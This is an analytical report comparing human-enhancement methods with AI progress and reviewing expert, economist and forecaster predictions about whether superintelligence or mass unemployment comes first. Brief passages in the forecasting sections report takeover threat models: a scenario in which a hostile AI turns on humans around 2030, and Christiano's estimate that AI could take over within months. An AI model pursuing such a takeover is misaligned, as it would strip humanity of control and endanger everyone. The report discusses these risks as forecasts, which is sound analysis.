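Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, thought iterated selection and brain emulation might be the only ways to raise human intelligence enough to affect how AI turns out. But it was unsure whether the effect would be good. Smarter people might be better at making AI safe, or they might build dangerous AI sooner, because building AI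 is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain implant could help an adult right away. It records electrical signals from neurons, and software translates them into cursor movements or words. So far the aim has been to restore lost abilities.

Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. It had enrolled 12 people by September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, selected targets on a screen at about 8 bits a second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits a second with a mouse.

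Speech implants show a similar gap. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* that a man with motor neurone disease could communicate with an implant at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of words correct. That was a large improvement for him, but people without such an illness speak at about 160 words a minute.

More electrodes will probably raise these rates. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second from its implant in sheep, twice the rate that Vinge thought would help stroke patients. But the test measured how well a computer could identify which sounds a sheep was hearing, so it doesn't show that a person could deliberately send 200 bits a second.

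The brain's own speed may be the limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people typing, speaking or playing video games produce only about 10 bits of information a second, although their senses take in vastly more. If thought is that slow, a faster connection would not help people make decisions faster. Enhancement would then require a device that does some of the thinking, as Kurzweil imagines, and no trial has tested one in a healthy person.

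AI helps brain implants most with decoding. Language models can predict a likely sentence from noisy brain signals, and a company can send better software to an implant already in someone's head. Each round of software improvement takes weeks or months. Better electrodes take years because they need new hardware, surgery and trials. Healthy people also have little reason to accept brain surgery while a keyboard works about as well.

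### Copying brains

Brain emulation would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because a company could copy an emulation in minutes. The first emulation would be hard to make, since it requires a map of the brain's neurons and their connections.

The first complete map of a nervous system, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, October 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

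The number of neurons in the largest complete map rose about 460-fold in 38 years, doubling every 4.3 years. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. At that pace, a complete human map would arrive early in the twenty-second century.

AI could shorten this greatly. Software now traces most of each neuron through the microscope images, and people correct its mistakes. Those corrections took an estimated 33 person-years for the fly. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so the project is practical only if machines do nearly all of the checking too. That might be possible within a few years, but someone would still have to slice and photograph a whole human brain at extremely high resolution.

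A map of the brain's connections is also far from enough to emulate a mind. It shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly they affect one another or how the connections change with learning. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly map that correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one reflex, and scientists have had the worm's map for 40 years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does. Building an emulation good enough to do research would probably require AI that could do the research itself.

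### Working with AI tools

AI tools can raise people's abilities without surgery or waiting for a new generation. But an employer can also use the AI without the person, so it is useful to compare a person using AI with both the person alone and the AI alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI, and the two working together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, presumably because people often overruled the AI when it was right.

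A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues illustrates the second case. Fifty doctors diagnosed difficult patient cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors had received no training in how to use it, so training might have brought their scores closer to GPT-4's.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 management consultants. When tasks suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished 12% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer.

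All these experiments used models that are now badly out of date, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's tools. The pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' results will probably last longer. People improve on the AI's work mainly in tasks where they are better than it, and each new model leaves fewer such tasks. Results were also better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, than when they were choosing between options, so people may remain useful for longer in open-ended work, including some research.

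### Skills lost through relying on AI

AI tools can also make people worse at working without them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

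In 2024 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems. When they then took an exam without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had a chatbot. A second version gave hints instead of answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had never had a chatbot.

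The same thing can happen to programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67% for the rest, and were not significantly faster. Developers who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who just had it write the code.

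Losing a skill such as long division matters little if the tool that replaces it is always available and reliable. Losing skills matters more if people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, which is one of the main jobs they might keep. Better AI would then make people rely on it more and leave them less able to supervise it, the reverse of the loop in which AI and people improve each other. The second Turkish chatbot suggests that companies can avoid some of this, but employers who want the work finished today have little reason to choose a tool that makes their staff do more of it.

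### Comparing the cycle times

Ord's point about generation times applies to people as much as to machines. Human enhancement can compound only as fast as enhanced people can help produce the next enhancement.

| Method | Gain per cycle | Time for one cycle | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 5 IQ points from five embryos, if Nucleus is right | About 26 years | Better genetic scores |
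| Embryo editing | Up to about half a point per edit | About 26 years, once it is safe | Help in finding which variants matter |
| Iterated selection | Perhaps 35 points from five rounds | About 28 years, once it works | Help in growing eggs and sperm |
| Brain implants | None yet for healthy people | Years for hardware, months for software | Better decoding |
| Brain emulation | Fast, copyable workers | Decades to the first one, then possibly days | Tracing and checking maps |
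| AI tools | Large on some tasks, none or negative on others | Months | Almost everything |

AI companies replace their best models within months. If they do so every six months, they will release about 50 generations of AI before a child born from an embryo selected today turns 25. To keep pace, embryo selection would have to raise human abilities as much in one generation as AI improves over those 50.

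Genetic methods could therefore affect which singularity comes first only if superintelligence and mass unemployment were both still decades away. That might happen if self-improvement faded early, or if governments stopped companies from building more capable AI for a generation. Iterated selection would then deserve the most attention, because its gains could be large enough to matter even if few parents used it. Its first real test will be growing a mature human egg from stem cells and showing that it produces healthy embryos.

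AI tools are the only enhancement that already changes fast enough to keep up with AI, but almost all of the improvement in each new version is in the model, and people improve much more slowly. For now, these tools may keep some workers employable by making them cost less per finished piece of work than the alternatives. That benefit ends in any job where the next model works better without a person.

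## What forecasters expect about the order

Most forecasts give a date for either an AI milestone or an economic change. Finding out which one forecasters expect first requires forecasts of both from the same people, and these are rare.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same odds for every occupation by 2116.

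These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can mix dough, run ovens, serve customers and do everything else in a bakery more cheaply than people, they can do a baker's job. The dates should be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the wording may explain some of the gap. They told people who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but left that instruction out of the question about occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, people also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably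 give a later date for all jobs.

Some respondents may also have read "full automation of labor" as the point when machines have actually replaced all workers, although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2116 date as one that requires economic deployment. If respondents read it that way, they expected machines to be capable of all work about seventy years before employers finished replacing people, which would leave plenty of time for superintelligence to come first. If they followed the instructions, their answers don't show whether the economic or the technological singularity would come first.

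Both dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 17 years when they asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and 34 years when they named years and asked for probabilities. The forecast date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116 in a single year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

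The answers about particular tasks are more useful for judging the order. Respondents expected that machines could wire a new home in 2040, prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2045, and solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs when asked for a job that would be among the last to become automatable. They therefore expected some skilled manual work to become automatable before the hardest intellectual work, as Chace's order requires. Instead, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, while electricians were still wiring homes.

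### What economists expect even if AI progress is rapid

The more recent *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) covers the economy directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants forecast the American economy first according to their overall expectations, then under three scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid.

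In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Automated researchers do years of work in months or days. This scenario is close to top-expert AI, and perhaps to the technological singularity. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows each group's median forecasts for mid-century. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

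| Group | Yearly growth, overall forecast | Yearly growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Participation is about 62% today. The economists expected unemployment of about 6% in the rapid scenario, so roughly 52% of American adults would still have jobs in 2050, compared with 59% now. Their answers therefore put something like superintelligence at least twenty years before the economic singularity, if that happens at all. However, these forecasts don't cover wages, so they don't show whether people could live on what those jobs paid.

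The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of answers and found about a 14% chance that rapid progress, if it happened, would push participation below 45% by 2050. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of both.

The forecasts for 2030 are easier to believe than those for 2050. Many of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. By 2050, firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that were already as cheap and reliable as people, and growth of 3.5% would still be slower than America's average of about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973. Some respondents may not have based their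 forecasts on the scenario as written.

Karger and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If so, evidence that AI research has sped up won't do much to settle the argument about jobs.

### What forecasting panels and platforms expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in that study, also runs a standing panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date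 was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. People often quote 2050 without saying that the date assumes it will. The definition also allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it outperforms, and at that price few of their jobs would yet be automatable. So AI could meet the definition years before it threatened many livelihoods.

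The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's growth forecasts from summer 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. A growth explosion requires 30%. These experts, like the economists, expect very capable AI to come long before a growth explosion.

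The panel's 2025 forecasts for jobs were mild too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20%. He also gives the panel's chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but members were predicting the panel's later verdict, not giving their own probability of rapid progress. According to a note on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account after readers objected.

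Even the industry leaders' forecasts imply that human-level AI will come first. They expected it between 2026 and 2029, and unemployment of 20% would still leave four-fifths of the workforce employed.

Prediction platforms provide less evidence about the order. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts from the platform Metaculus with those of more than a dozen named people, but the forecasts cover only when AI will automate mental work, not whether superintelligence will already exist by then.

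Professional economic forecasters expect very little change over the next year or so. In June 2026, participants in the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2026) predicted economic growth of 2.0% for 2026 and 1.8% for the first half of 2027. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that its panel expected American unemployment to be about 4.4% in mid-2027, and even the most pessimistic quarter of the panel expected only about 4.7%.

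### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects far more to happen in 2027. On 10 November 2026 it moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

A simple calculation gives the same result. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, then AI accounts for 0.8. Without AI's help the pace would be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The result depends heavily on both of METR's numbers:

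| Overall speed-up | AI's contribution if it caused half the increase | If it caused 80% | If it caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3 times |

METR said it would not be surprised by either 1.3 or 3, so even with the share fixed at 80%, AI's contribution could be a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1.

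Speeding up progress 1.7-fold would also require much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because research depends on chips as well as people. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to become about 2.6 times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the first automated AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for an automated AI researcher |
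|---|---|
| Assume AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on a capability index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
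| Keep only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Filtering that forecast to match METR's estimate would leave less than 4% of its futures, and they would be the wrong ones if the estimate is a little too high. When an uncertain measurement conflicts with a model, we should usually move part of the way towards the measurement, unless we have decided that the model is bad. Lifland and colleagues suspect that something is wrong with the model, and when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

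The forecasters all think an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to do so.

The update is about AI milestones, but the group's earlier scenario implies that superintelligence comes first, by two or three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a hostile AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The short-range economic forecasts don't contradict this order. If both groups are right, the first automated AI researcher could be in use while American unemployment is still below 5%.

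### Other revisions in November 2026

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers the revisions, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Paul Christiano's revised forecast matters most for the order, because he made the best-known case that the economy would speed up first. He now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over in as little as six to twelve months and wants companies to pause until they are much better at controlling it. Christiano's 2018 argument could still be right if AI improves slowly, but he no longer seems confident that it will.

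Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people changed their minds only after METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He thinks many forecasters are making up for not updating earlier.

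Others remain much further from the new forecasts, such as Ege Erdil with his median date of 2040 for full automation.

### How independent the forecasts are

The November revisions are not independent pieces of evidence. METR's report was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to it too. If the report is wrong, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

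Outsiders also can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the public version omits even METR's reasons for ruling out extra computing power as the cause. Anyone who uses the 1.7 figure is therefore relying on METR's judgement as well as its data.

The methods in the table are also not fully independent. At least three of them depend on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence for the dates than it looks. Google DeepMind's report that it had not sped up significantly is only a weak reason to doubt the dates, because another company could build the first automated AI researcher.

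The economists' and the forecasting panel's answers don't have this problem, because they predate METR's report. But they are now between five months and more than a year old, and both projects involve the same institute and use similar scenarios. Asking the same panel the same questions again would be the most useful next step. If members now expected capable AI sooner but left their employment forecasts unchanged, they would be predicting a longer gap between capable AI and job losses.

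### Past errors in both directions

The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions within two years. Its forecasts have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* treats 2027 as the most likely year for an intelligence explosion; Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the previous model did |
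| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of an automated AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect an automated AI researcher in 2027 |

The 2025 scenario was too fast, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had reached only about 65% of its pace, later revised to 75%. The December 2025 model then seems to have been too slow. The AI Futures Project had lengthened its dates partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated, but METR's estimate suggests a larger speedup. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April changes partly to Anthropic's revenue growing tenfold a year. Those changes were much smaller than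 November's. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they felt somewhat more confident in their forecasts.

Forecasters are right to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a group whose dates have moved by years in both directions could easily have to move them again.

The forecasting panel's known errors mostly come from expecting AI to progress more slowly than it has. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. In 2025, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, and it has since done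 so. That one event doesn't prove that 20% was too low, but combined with the rapid progress on software tasks, it suggests that the panel's date of 2050 is too late.

Nobody can yet say the same about the panel's economic forecasts, most of which are for 2030 or later. AI forecasters have done worse outside their own field. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up well. He expected chatbots to be followed by models that write notes to themselves and then by agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo thinks economic change is also much harder to predict than technical progress, and that the methods forecasters use for one can give the wrong answer for the other. Kokotajlo's record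 is therefore a better reason to trust his group's dates for automated research than its account of how soon afterwards people will lose their jobs.
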